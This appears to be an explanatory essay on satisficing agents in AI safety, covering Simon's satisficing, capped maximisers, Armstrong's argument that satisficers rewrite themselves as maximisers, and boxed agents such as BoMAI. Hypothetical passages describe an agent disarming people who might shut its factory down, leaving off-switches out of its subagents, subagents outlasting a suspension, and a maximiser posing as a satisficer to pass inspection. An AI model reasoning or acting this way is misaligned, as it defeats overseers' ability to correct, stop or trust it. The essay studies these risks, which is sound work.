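# Satisficing agents and the pressure to become maximisers: does a bounded goal remain bounded?

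## What does it mean to tell an agent to do well enough?

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how people and firms make choices. Artificial intelligence safety researchers later borrowed it to design an agent that would do its job and otherwise leave the world alone. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a program. A goal that requires only enough looked like an easy way to get such an agent. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that the agent could meet its modest target by turning itself into an agent with no limits. Whether the argument holds depends on what "enough" means, which differs between agent designs.

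### Utility and the maximiser

Decision theory usually starts from an agent that always wants the best. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, listed what a theorist needs in order to describe one: the actions open to the agent, the outcomes that might follow, the probability of each outcome given each action, and a number for each outcome that says how good it is by the agent's own standard. The assignment of these numbers to outcomes is the agent's utility function. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

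E[U | a] = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here *a* is the action and the sum runs over every outcome *s*. An action that is equally likely to lead to an outcome worth 4 or one worth 10 has an expected utility of 7. A maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility.

Utility in this sense need not involve pleasure or self-interest. A common example in writing on AI is an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes. This maximiser prefers a million and one paperclips to a million, and no number is ever enough. If one plan raises the expected number by even a thousandth of a paperclip over another, the maximiser chooses that plan, whatever else the plan does to the world.

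### Simon's satisficing

Simon doubted that anyone could follow the maximiser's rule outside simple cases. The chooser would have to foresee every outcome and assign each a definite value and a probability, and he saw no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complex. He replaced the scale of values with just two, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house in 1955 might decide that $15,000 is acceptable. This price is the seller's aspiration level, and the seller considers offers as they arrive and accepts the first one that reaches it.

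Satisficing can save an enormous amount of effort. A chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. Simon tried this approach on two middle-game positions. Sixteen further moves, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but by looking only for a clearly good line, he had to examine fewer than 100.

An obvious objection is that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both offers are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers for a house often arrive one at a time, so the seller must answer one before seeing the next. He added that a two-valued scale may be a tolerable approximation of the true scale when extra money does the seller less and less good. Neither reply covers a seller who holds both offers at once, and Simon does not seem to have thought that such a seller would take the lower one.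 In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, the philosopher Slote (1985) quotes Simon's remark that a firm with several options above its aspiration level will choose the best of those it knows about.

Aspiration levels also change. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon's (1978) Nobel lecture, describes them as rising where good alternatives are plentiful and falling where they are scarce. For example, a seller who gets no offers at $15,000 for three months lowers the price to $14,000. This adjustment tends to end the search. The formal satisficers discussed below lack it because their designer sets a fixed target.

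### Two reasons to stop

Suppose a seller has a firm offer of $150,000, and the buyer will wait a month. She thinks that keeping the house on the market for that month has a one in five chance of bringing $160,000, so the expected gain from waiting is $2,000. If a month of mortgage payments, viewings and worry costs her the equivalent of $3,000, she does better to sell now. She settles for less than the highest price she might get because searching further would cost more than the expected gain. This is instrumental satisficing, a form of maximising that takes the costs of search into account. Tenenbaum (2015), in *Acting and satisficing*, describes such a person as a local satisficer and a global maximiser, because she satisfices on price but maximises once her time and peace of mind are counted.

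Simon worked out the exact version for house sales. The best acceptance price on any day equals the price the seller can expect if she refuses today and chooses well afterwards. If tomorrow is the last day, and tomorrow's offer is equally likely to be $14,000 or $18,000, she should refuse anything under $16,000 today. The economist George Stigler later built an influential theory of search on the same principle, that one searches until the cost of looking further equals the return. Simon objected that the calculation brings back the burden he wanted to remove. Over many days, it requires the probabilities of offers for each day, which real sellers do not have, whereas a seller who satisfices needs only the figure of $15,000.

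Instrumental satisficing restrains a machine only while doing better takes substantial effort, which is a weakness for its designer. A program that can examine another million plans with almost no effort has no reason to stop at the first decent one, and the same goes for carrying plans out. A limit that holds even when effort is negligible requires genuine satisficing, which means accepting less even when getting more would take no extra effort.

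Slote gives the fullest defence of it. In one example, an office worker in mid-afternoon, neither hungry nor full, has a refrigerator of free snacks beside the desk. The worker would enjoy a snack, is not on a diet and is not worried about spoiling dinner, but turns it down because things are fine as they are. In another, a fairy-tale hero with one wish asks for enough money to live comfortably, knowing that he could have asked for more. Slote also returns to the house. A buyer has made a firm, acceptable offer and does not expect a reply for several days, so the seller could wait for a better bid without losing this one, but accepts at once. Slote sees nothing irrational in any of these people, who have enough and do not care about getting more.

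Philip Pettit, another philosopher, objected that the moderate person has a reason to choose what is good enough but no reason to choose it *over* what is better. Slote had two answers. The first is that people often choose without a reason to prefer one option. He recalls reading that the British politician Arthur Balfour once spent twenty minutes looking for a reason to take the left or the right staircase up to a party, and nobody thinks reason required this of him. The second is that a moderate person does have a reason to decline great wealth, because it is much more than she needs, though this reason will not move a maximiser. The first answer is weak because the staircases were equally good, unlike the moderate person's options. The second is better, but Slote applies it cautiously. In a footnote he declines to say that a moderate seller should turn down a firm $90,000 when $80,000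 is also on offer. Tenenbaum reports that Slote has since changed his mind.

Goh argues in *We Are Optimizers* that genuine satisficing is not rational. Goh imagines a seller called Moe with five firm offers, each 20 per cent above the one before, with no delay between them and only price at stake. If Moe takes the fourth, he must have a reason for thinking it good enough and the third not, and the only reason available is that the fourth is higher. That reason also favours the fifth over the fourth. Moe might bring in another value, such as friendship with the fourth buyer or a liking for moderation, but then the fourth offer is the best one for him overall, and he is optimising. Slote claims that reasons depend on a person's outlook. Goh replies that if whatever a person happens to find reasonable is reasonable, no choice can be ruled out as irrational.

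When a single scale measures everything that matters, Goh has the stronger argument, and Slote nearly concedes this in a footnote. Tenenbaum, who also defends satisficing, thinks it obviously irrational to choose $150,000 over $160,000 when both are available and all else is equal. He defends satisficing for vaguer aims, such as Mary's aim of running a marathon some day. Her aim doesn't determine a best moment to train or rest, so she has nothing to maximise. This defence doesn't cover an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips, because that aim isn't vague in this way.

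An engineer can still easily write a genuine satisficer, such as a program that accepts any plan worth at least 9, whether or not a philosopher would call it rational. But the dispute shows that the engineer has to decide whether to put moderation in the utility function. If it goes in, the result is a maximiser with an unusual utility function, as Goh would predict. If it stays outside, the program has grounds to accept a plan but, as Pettit complained, none for choosing among the plans it accepts. The AI literature uses "satisficer" for both kinds of agent.

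### The formal versions

Given a utility function U and a target *t*, a capped maximiser maximises a utility function that stops rising once U reaches *t*. In the simplest case it maximises E[min(U, *t*)], so any outcome better than *t* counts as exactly *t*. A threshold satisficer, called simply a "satisficer" from here on, accepts any option whose expected utility reaches *t*. A band satisficer accepts only options whose expected utility lies between a lower and an upper bound.

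A capped maximiser caps the value of each possible outcome before averaging, whereas a threshold satisficer averages first and then checks whether the result meets its target. In Armstrong's example, an agent has a target of 9 paperclips and is 90 per cent sure it has made 10. Its expected number is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which meets a threshold satisficer's target. A capped maximiser counts the 10 as 9, so its expected score is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which it can still raise by making sure.

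Three options show the differences. Option A produces 9 paperclips for certain. Option B has a 90 per cent chance of producing a million paperclips and a 10 per cent chance of producing none. Option C, which a reader proposed in the discussion below Armstrong's post, produces 10¹⁰¹ paperclips with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and otherwise none. 10¹⁰¹ is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is practically zero, but the expected number of paperclips is the product of the two, which is 10.

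| Agent | What it compares | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Expected paperclips | 9 | 900,000 | 10 | Takes B |
| Capped maximiser, cap 9 | Expected paperclips, counting no outcome above 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | Takes A |
| Threshold satisficer, target 9 | Expected paperclips against 9 | 9 | 900,000 | 10 | Accepts all three |
| Band satisficer, 9 to 9.5 | Expected paperclips against both bounds | 9 | 900,000 | 10 | Accepts only A |

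All three of the limited agents have a "bounded goal" of about nine paperclips, but they accept different options. The capped maximiser accepts only the safe option, A. The threshold satisficer is as willing to take the plain maximiser's favourite, or a gamble that will almost surely leave it with nothing, as it is to make nine paperclips. The seller in Simon's 1955 paper looks for an action *all* of whose possible outcomes are satisfactory, and only A passes that test. B and C qualify only under a later standard, which requires a satisfactory average instead.

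The band satisficer did well partly because of the bounds chosen. Another reader in the same discussion suggested a band from 8 to 11, which would allow option C. Even the narrow band allows a gamble with 9.2 chances in a million of producing a million paperclips, since the expected number is 9.2. An upper bound on the expected number therefore does not limit how many paperclips the agent may end up making.

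The definition of a threshold satisficer doesn't specify which of three acceptable options it chooses. A maximiser rarely has this difficulty because exact ties for first place are uncommon, but a satisficer usually has several acceptable options. The most natural solution is Simon's, which is to examine options in some order and stop at the first acceptable one. A reader commenting on Armstrong (2015), in *Defining a limited satisficer*, described such an agent, whose utility function, threshold and order of proposals fully determine its choice. It makes nine paperclips if A comes up first and takes the hopeless gamble if C does.

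The order of proposals therefore provides much of the restraint that people expect from the threshold. The same reader wanted proposals to run roughly from little effort and few side effects to a great deal of both. An agent keeping a room at the right brightness would then sensibly consider the curtains early on, and a satellite to block the sun very late. But somebody has to define what counts as effort and as a side effect, because the threshold doesn't specify either. Without such an ordering, as another commenter observed, a plan to make ten paperclips and a plan to make ten paperclips and kill everyone are equally acceptable, and the agent may choose whichever its search finds first.

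The level of the target matters too, because a fixed target restrains an agent only if the agent can reach it with room to spare. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studies learning agents that choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, like a gambler choosing among slot machines, and try to find one whose average reward exceeds a set level. The agent scores each option by multiplying its share of past trials by how far its average reward is above or below the level. Once some options are good enough, the agent stays with them and favours those it has tried most. While none is, it turns to those it has tried least. If the level is halfway between the best option and the second best, only the best satisfies it, so satisficing is the same as optimising. If the level is above every option, the agent never settles. The paper's remedy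 is the one Simon described, which is to let the level adjust to experience.

### Why designers wanted such an agent

Simon saw satisficing as a way to cope with limited powers of thought, but its appeal in AI safety comes from the worry that an agent's powers might be very great. Armstrong writes that a maximiser will try to squeeze every drop of utility out of the universe, while a satisficer will be content at a certain level. His 2015 post describes the satisficer many people have in mind as an agent that makes the minimum effort, disturbs the outside world no more than it must, and would rather leave the job undone than make a mess doing it. He adds that the standard definition guarantees none of this. It consists of a utility function and a threshold, and includes neither effort nor disturbance.

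The gap widens once the agent can write software. So far the options have been ways of making paperclips, but a capable program can also change its own code, including the part that decides what to accept. This is called self-modification, and the rewritten agent is called the successor. A program can also leave itself unchanged and create a subagent, a separate agent that it builds, copies or hires to do part of its task. A threshold satisficer judges these acts as it judges any other, by how many paperclips it expects to result. The definition of a threshold satisficer does not require its successor or subagents to be satisficers too.

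## Does a ceiling on the goal stop an agent from wanting more resources?

The capped maximiser chose nine certain paperclips over a 90 per cent chance of a million. Designers hope for that kind of moderation, but the agent chose this way because certainty raises its score. An agent that gains nothing from more paperclips can still gain from being surer that it has enough, and extra resources can make it surer. It is also already a maximiser, so it can act like one without first rewriting itself.

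### Checking without end

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification, and it can replace any that fails. Each batch of tests makes the agent slightly more certain that it has met its goal, though by much less than the batch before. If no other action has a higher expected utility, the agent keeps testing and acquiring resources to test with. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom changed the goal to making exactly one million paperclips, and added that the agent can never quite rule out having hallucinated them or having false memories of making them.

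Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 if the order is right and 0 otherwise, and is 99 per cent sure the order is right. An inspection has a 90 per cent chance of catching any fault, which the agent then repairs. One inspection raises the chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999, and a second, independent inspection raises it to 0.9999. These probabilities are also the agent's expected utilities, so it prefers two inspections to one and three to two.

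Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the same point with an agent whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility in itself, but the agent still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car above one with a 0.999 chance, and a second car helps in case something is wrong with the first. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it even slightly more likely that at least one is pink, the agent prefers to do so. If the goal were *exactly* one pink car, a second would spoil the result, so the agent would put its resources into inspection instead of spares.

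According to Arbital, an agent will use up all the energy in the universe if, for every plan that leaves some energy unspent, the agent prefers another plan that spends one more erg. (An erg is about a hundredth of the energy needed to lift a one-gram paperclip by a millimetre.) A maximiser picks a plan that no other plan beats, so under this condition it picks one that leaves no energy unspent.

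Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* argues that a capped goal can meet this condition, using the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron. The broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full and 0 otherwise. Even when the cauldron looks full, the broomstick's cameras may be faulty or its memory corrupt. Under Cromwell's rule, a principle of probability theory, a reasoner should never be completely certain of a matter of fact. The broomstick therefore always has some doubt that the cauldron is full, and it adds another bucket to reduce that doubt.

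Cromwell's rule doesn't quite establish that an agent will always want more resources, because it guarantees only that some doubt remains, and more resources may not reduce that doubt. Bostrom notes that in the standard formal models, information that could never affect a decision has no value, so an inspection is worth making only if the agent could repair a fault it found. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the agent can always find some use of resources that makes success more likely. This is plausible over a very long stretch of effort, since a capable agent can duplicate its sensors, keep spares and guard the finished product. But whether the premise holds depends on the agent's circumstances, and a ceiling on its utility function doesn't change that.

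Soares (2017) also uses the cauldron in a talk, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. He imagines a broom that has resources to spare and is 99.9 per cent sure the cauldron is full. It keeps fetching water in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim. Extra buckets earn no extra points, but Soares argues that the goal is still open-ended because the broom maximises its *expected* score, which it can keep pushing towards the ceiling.

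### What the price of effort does

People stop checking because checking costs them something. To see how much work the cost does, suppose that an agent has a 90 per cent chance of success before it makes any extra effort, and that each unit of effort halves the chance of failure. After *e* units, the chance of success is 1 − 0.1 × 2^(−e). If each unit costs *c*, measured on the same scale as the utility of 1 for success, the agent maximises

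1 − 0.1 × 2^(−e) − c × e

When *c* is 0.001, the sixth unit of effort raises the chance of success by about 0.0016, which is more than *c*. The seventh would raise it by about 0.0008, so the agent stops at six. In general, it stops near *e* = log₂(0.0693/*c*). Dividing *c* by a thousand adds about ten units, and if *c* is zero, the agent never stops.

The chance of failure falls quickly if each unit of effort halves it. If the chance after *e* units is instead 0.1/(1 + *e*), it falls more slowly, and lowering the penalty for effort has a much larger effect.

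| Cost per unit | Units of effort if each halves the chance of failure | Units of effort if the chance of failure is 0.1/(1 + e) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 6 | about 9 |
| 0.000001 | about 16 | about 315 |
| 0.000000001 | about 26 | about 10,000 |
| 0 | no stopping point | no stopping point |

The ceiling is the same in every row, so the differences between rows come entirely from the price. The number of paperclips doesn't appear in either formula, so cutting the order from a million to ten would change the result only if it changed how quickly effort removes doubt.

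The ceiling does limit the agent's effort once each unit of effort carries a penalty, *c*. The chance of failure is only 0.1 at the start, so effort can gain the agent at most 0.1, and it will never make more than 0.1/*c* units of effort, whatever the shape of the curve. If *c* is 0.001, the limit is 100 units. Under the same penalty, an agent without a ceiling would carry on for ever if each unit of effort produced another paperclip worth more than the penalty.

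So the designer needs to know why further effort would leave the agent worse off. The house seller who sold early avoided more mortgage payments and viewings. An agent whose utility depends only on paperclips loses no utility by continuing, unless the effort uses up something needed for the paperclips.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow warns against assuming that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try, because it would take time and he might fail. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could get resources easily. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small is assuming something about its desires. This is a good objection to forecasts about an agent whose desires nobody knows. It has less force against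 claims about a capped maximiser, because the designer has specified that agent's desires and saving effort is not among them.

Bostrom also expects expansion to require fewer physical resources as technology improves. Once an agent can build a space probe that copies itself, it can reach a large part of the observable universe by launching just one. Expansion might then be worthwhile even if the extra resources brought very little benefit. A designer could respond by writing a penalty into the utility function, such as a fixed amount for each joule used, which better technology would not reduce. A participant in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, suggested limiting the energy an agent expends or the matter it moves, counting all activity under its control.

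The last part of that suggestion is the hardest. If the penalty covers only the energy the agent itself uses, the agent can avoid it by getting another machine to do the work. The penalty also has to measure what the designer cares about, since a plan can use little energy and still do great harm. Penalising side effects directly would come closer to that, but Arbital points out that a maximiser would then push the measured side effects as close to zero as it could. It might find strange ways to improve the twentieth decimal place, and any flaw in the measure would be under the same optimisation pressure as the original goal.

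### Other goals and other people

Most people have many aims, so time spent recounting paperclips is taken from the others. We would naturally expect the same of a machine with several goals. In the calculation above, *c* would then be the value of the best alternative use of each unit of effort.

Competing goals make an agent leave resources unused only if at least one goal is better served by leaving them alone, as a goal of preserving forests would be. Suppose an agent has to make ten paperclips, fill a cauldron and paint a car, with a ceiling on each. It will stop checking the paperclips when checking the cauldron becomes more useful, but it can always use another unit of resources for one of the three tasks, so it leaves none unused. Soares similarly criticises Mickey's program for scoring only the cauldron and omitting everything else Mickey cares about. Adding the missing terms would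 help, but a designer who could list and weigh them all would need a ceiling much less.

Taking resources can also be dangerous for the agent. Suppose it has made its million paperclips and puts the chance of a miscount at one in a billion. It could take over a power station to run more counts, but people might respond by wrecking the factory and the paperclips in it. If the agent thinks there is even a one in a million chance of this, the takeover risks a thousand times more than it could gain. The ceiling helps a lot here, because an agent with almost nothing left to gain should refuse almost any gamble, while an uncapped maximiser might accept this one to make more paperclips.

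The protection lasts only while taking resources is riskier than leaving people alone. Suppose an agent must make exactly ten million paperclips in every year of a contract, and only an unbroken run counts as success. People left alone have a 1 per cent chance each year of shutting the factory. Trying to disarm them carries a single 5 per cent chance of ruining everything, but removes the danger if it works. Over a five-year contract, leaving people alone carries a 4.9 per cent risk, so the agent leaves them alone. Over a ten-year contract with the same yearly target, the risk is 9.6 per cent, so the agent tries to disarm them.

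These figures are invented, and the risk of attacking would be far above 5 per cent for a machine that people can easily switch off. Bostrom accepts that agents facing rivals of similar power may find that expansion is not worth the resources it takes, but adds that strategic considerations complicate the matter in ways nobody yet fully understands. His strongest predictions concern an agent with no serious opposition. Resistance also protects only what somebody is willing and able to defend, so it would not deter an agent from using uninhabited parts of space.

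Gallow proves that an agent whose desires are drawn at random in a particular way is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In his example with three actions, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He also points out that leaving less to chance is different from gaining power or ability. An agent that makes itself cleverer may not know what its cleverer self will choose. The capped maximiser has a stronger reason to seek certainty than Gallow's random agent, because its utility function rewards certainty about one particular result. But it would still have to compare the uncertainty that new resources remove with the uncertainty that acquiring them creates.

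### Deadlines

Gallow describes a goal that seems to give an agent no reason to hoard resources. His imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving her own mind, inventing new technology or stockpiling resources would be irrational because it would delay the delivery.

That is persuasive until the milk arrives. Afterwards, Sia may wonder whether she left it at the wrong house or whether her memory of the delivery is false. If she did make a mistake, she still wants to deliver the milk as soon as possible. Checking is therefore worth something to her, because she would set out again if she found a mistake. A late delivery never becomes useless, so her goal allows the same endless checking as the order for paperclips.

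But if Sia is told to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing she does after that can change whether it arrived on time. Information about the delivery can no longer affect anything she cares about, so by Bostrom's rule it has no value. The same is true after the deadline for an order of a million paperclips by midnight. A limit on quantity removes the reason to check only if it comes with a limit on time.

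The deadline has to be a definite time. A discount rate, which makes later results count for less, would not be enough to end expansion. Bostrom considers whether an agent that discounts the future at a steady rate would eventually stop sending out probes. Resources obtained in 100 million years are worth almost nothing to it today, but the resources needed to launch a probe then are also worth almost nothing to it today. The discount shrinks both, so expansion remains worthwhile if it was worthwhile before.

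Even if the goal has a definite deadline, the agent can't be certain that the deadline has passed. It learns the time from a clock, and under Cromwell's rule it should give some probability to the clock being wrong. If the broomstick's clock shows five past one, there is still a tiny chance that the clock is fast and that another bucket would count. This chance shrinks as the afternoon goes on, and the slightest penalty for effort would outweigh it. But without a penalty, it gives the broomstick a reason to continue.

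Before the deadline, the agent works as hard as it can. In the first version of the calculation, an agent that can use two units of effort a minute, with no penalty for effort, will use all 20 in ten minutes, which reduces the chance of failure to about one in ten million. An agent fifty times as fast will use 1,000 units. A deadline limits total effort to the agent's speed multiplied by the time available, so a faster agent can use more effort before the same deadline.

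Short deadlines discourage large projects. A power station that takes five years to build cannot help with a delivery due in ten minutes. *Superintelligence 12* argues that short time horizons and goals that need few resources make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable than working directly on the task. Limiting the goal in space doesn't have this effect. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet would still have reason to gather resources from far beyond it, both to build computers that plan the best use of the planet and to defend it.

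### What the deadline leaves running

A deadline in the utility function determines which results count, but it doesn't stop the machines an agent builds to produce them. Suppose the broomstick has until 1pm to fill the cauldron and builds a dozen smaller brooms to help. After 1pm, the helpers continue unless it gave them a reason to stop, and its utility is the same whether they stop or flood the town.

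The broomstick may even have a reason to leave out the off switch, a timer that should shut its helpers down at 1pm. The timer might go off early by mistake. If there is a one in a million chance that this would leave the cauldron empty, omitting the timer slightly raises the chance of success. A capped maximiser will therefore omit it if its goal gives no value to the helpers stopping. A careful human engineer would accept the tiny loss of reliability because they care about what happens after 1pm.

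The cartoon broomstick builds subagents that go on pouring water after Mickey tries to destroy it. Similarly, Soares describes how a system meant to suspend itself when someone presses a button might meet the technical definition of "suspended" while a child agent it had built went on filling the cauldron. Soares and Arbital also warn about parts of the agent's own program. A routine that tries to improve memory use as far as possible is an open-ended maximiser, even if it serves a task that ends at 1pm.

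A time limit can do more when the agent's surroundings support it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) introduces a theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It works in episodes with a fixed number of steps, receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and tries to maximise only the total for the current episode. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types replies and rewards. No information can leave while the door is closed, and the episode ends if the operator opens the door to leave.

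BoMAI has already received all the reward it is trying to maximise by the time its words can affect the outside world. Power outside the room therefore cannot help it, even if it can see how to get some. The argument would fail if the room were not sealed, because an agent with an internet connection and an hour-long episode could recruit help in the first half hour and use that help to take control of its reward in the second.

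Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would, so in theory the restriction doesn't make it useless. The design is far from practical, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives to it. The safety result also depends on an assumption about the world models the agent learns, and it applies only after enough episodes. Even then, BoMAI only becomes indifferent to outside power. The operator may leave the room with a plan or a piece of code that changes a great deal outside, and BoMAI's reward doesn't penalise any harm this causes.

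## Why would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser, or build one?

A capped maximiser keeps working because extra certainty raises its score. A threshold satisficer has no such reason, since every option that reaches its target is acceptable. If its target is nine paperclips and it expects to make nine, it need not acquire more steel. Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that this agent may still become a maximiser, because doing so is one way to reach the target.

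### The argument step by step

The post is only a few paragraphs long and runs several steps together. Written out separately, they are:

1. Expected utility, measured by U, is at least as high if an agent that maximises U exists as if an otherwise identical agent that satisfices on U exists.
2. A satisficer that can improve its own program can easily turn itself into a maximiser of U.
3. Working out and carrying out a complicated plan is hard.
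4. So if the satisficer could reach its target by a complicated plan, it could also reach it by becoming a maximiser, and that is the easier way.

Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers have programmed a very effective ban on becoming or building maximisers.

In symbols, the first step is:

E[U | a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U exists]

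The argument works backwards from the last decision, where the maximiser takes the option with the highest expected utility and the satisficer takes one that is good enough but may not be the best. At the decision before that, the maximiser knows it will choose well next time, so each option is worth at least as much to it as to the satisficer, and it again takes the best one. The same reasoning applies to every earlier decision.

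One reader objected that a maximiser would buy any lottery ticket with a positive expected return, while a satisficer might not. Armstrong agreed that a satisficer can be more averse to risk, but replied that this makes it worse at raising expected utility. Step 1 compares the two agents on expected U, as estimated by the agent deciding whether to change, and doesn't claim that maximisers are wiser or safer.

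### Would the maximiser stay a maximiser?

A satisficer would gain little by becoming a maximiser if the new agent soon rewrote itself as something else. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied a theoretical agent that can modify itself at every step as well as act in the world. They proved that self-modification is harmless for a maximiser that foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its current utility function.

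In one of their examples, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it set its utility function to 1, whatever happens on the board. An agent that judged the future by the new function would use the bug, because it would then get a utility of 1 even if it lost. An agent that judged the future by its current function would leave the bug alone, because using it would make the agent stop trying to win. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives an earlier result, due to Hibbard, that an optimal agent never rewrites itself if it does so only when this strictly increases expected utility.

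These results assume a perfect maximiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if an agent's choices can fall short of the best by a small amount, ε. In their model, the agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future. If each step counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, getting a utility of 1 at every step from now on is worth 10 in total.

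Suppose ε is 0.01, and the agent considers rewriting itself as a program that works perfectly for 66 steps and then does nothing for ever. Judged from the first step, idleness that far in the future reduces the total value by slightly less than 0.01, so the agent may accept the rewrite. But the machine is then useless to anyone who still needs it at step 67. Tětek and colleagues prove that the loss can grow exponentially in this way if we measure it when it happens. Measured from the start, it never exceeds ε, so step 1 of the argument remains almost true for an agent that nearly maximises. But such an agent is not guaranteed to avoid rewriting itself into something useless.

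### A world that punishes maximisers

Armstrong allows one exception to step 1, which is that other agents might penalise a maximiser specifically for being one. Suppose a factory owner reads every program's code before letting it run the machines, and accepts satisficers but not maximisers. A satisficer that rewrote itself as a maximiser would then make no paperclips.

The exception applies only if the owner reacts to the code itself. If he instead shut down any program that tried to buy a second factory, a maximiser would foresee this and might not try. A reader suggested that a satisficer would make modest demands instead of taking over the world, since trying this would arouse opposition and might fail. But a maximiser that expected a takeover to fail would also make modest demands.

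Everitt and colleagues rule out this exception by assuming that the agent's beliefs are modification-independent. This means that its predictions about what it will see next depend on its record of what it has done and seen, but not on any entries about changes to its own program. The factory breaks this assumption because the owner's response depends on one of those entries. Everitt and colleagues consider the assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity.

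A designer could try to make the exception hold by inspecting programs and rejecting maximisers. The inspection would have to determine how each program makes choices, because a maximiser that expected a behavioural test could act like a satisficer until the test ended.

### Why the change might be easy

Step 2 is plausible for an agent that can edit its own code. A satisficer's program already includes U, a way to estimate an option's expected utility, and a rule that ends the search at the first option to reach the target. If the agent replaces that rule with one that keeps the best option so far and continues searching, it becomes a rough maximiser. The new program searches for longer but is no more sophisticated than the old one.

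The rewrite lets the satisficer commit itself before it has a plan, though the maximiser still has to do the hard work in step 3 of finding a plan and carrying it out. Someone who can't see how to win a game of chess may still be confident that a strong chess program would win from the same position. Similarly, a satisficer can accept the change without knowing what the maximiser will do, as long as it is confident that the result will be good enough.

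The conclusion also rests on the unstated assumption that the agent favours easy ways to reach its target or considers them first. One reader pointed out that Armstrong's conclusion follows if easy options come up first and rewriting itself is one of them. An agent that considered every ordinary way of bending wire first would rarely get as far as considering changes to its own code.

Another reader asked why the agent would need to rewrite itself. If acting like a maximiser is the way to reach the target, a satisficer could simply do that.

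### The game show

A third reader answered with a hypothetical game show. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, plays a game that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, he offers her 10. Sally knows the rules in advance.

As a satisficer, Sally will take the 9, because it meets her target. Before the toss, she therefore expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 paperclips, which is too few. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and take the 10, so it would expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally can therefore reach her target by rewriting herself as a maximiser before the toss.

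The example doesn't depend on a fair coin. If the probability of winning is *p*, the two expectations are:

Satisficer: (1 − p) × 8 + p × 9 = 8 + p

Maximiser: (1 − p) × 8 + p × 10 = 8 + 2p

The maximiser reaches 9 if *p* is at least ½. The satisficer reaches it only if *p* is 1.

| Chance of winning | Sally stays a satisficer | Sally becomes a maximiser | What reaches the target of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
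| 0.4 | 8.4 | 8.8 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 9 | Only the change |
| 0.9 | 8.9 | 9.8 | Only the change |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | Both |

So whenever *p* is at least ½ but less than 1, Sally's own modest target gives her a reason to change. The game's structure is common, although the reader who invented it called it contrived. An early event may turn out badly, and the agent can keep its average on target only by exceeding the target when things go well. To average 9 with a fair coin, Sally must get 10 if she wins, because she will get only 8 if she loses. Once she has won, however, she no longer needs to make up for a possible 8, so 9 is enough again.

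Sally takes the 9 because the example assumes that she accepts the first acceptable prize, as Simon's house seller does. The definition of a satisficer would also allow her to refuse it, since 9 and 10 are both acceptable after she has won. If she refused the 9 half the time, she would expect 8 + 1.5*p*, and she could stay as she is if *p* were at least ⅔. But with a fair coin, she would have to be certain to refuse the 9, since any chance of taking it brings her expectation below the target.

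A later post, *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, describes satisficers as not even reflectively consistent. A way of deciding is reflectively consistent if an agent using it would approve of continuing to use it. Sally's fails this test just before the toss.

Sally does not have to become a maximiser, though. She could raise her target to 10 for the evening, or add one line to her program that refuses the first offer. Either change would give her the same 9 expected paperclips. The game show therefore proves that a satisficer sometimes needs to change, which is less than Armstrong's title claims. Becoming a maximiser would work even if she knew nothing about the prizes, however, so it might be the simplest change for an agent that expects many such offers but can't predict them.

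### Choosing the whole plan in advance

Sally would not need to rewrite herself if she could commit before the toss to what she will do after it. Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses a policy in advance, which is a rule that gives its action in every situation it might meet. It then follows that policy even if something it learns later makes another action look better or equally good.

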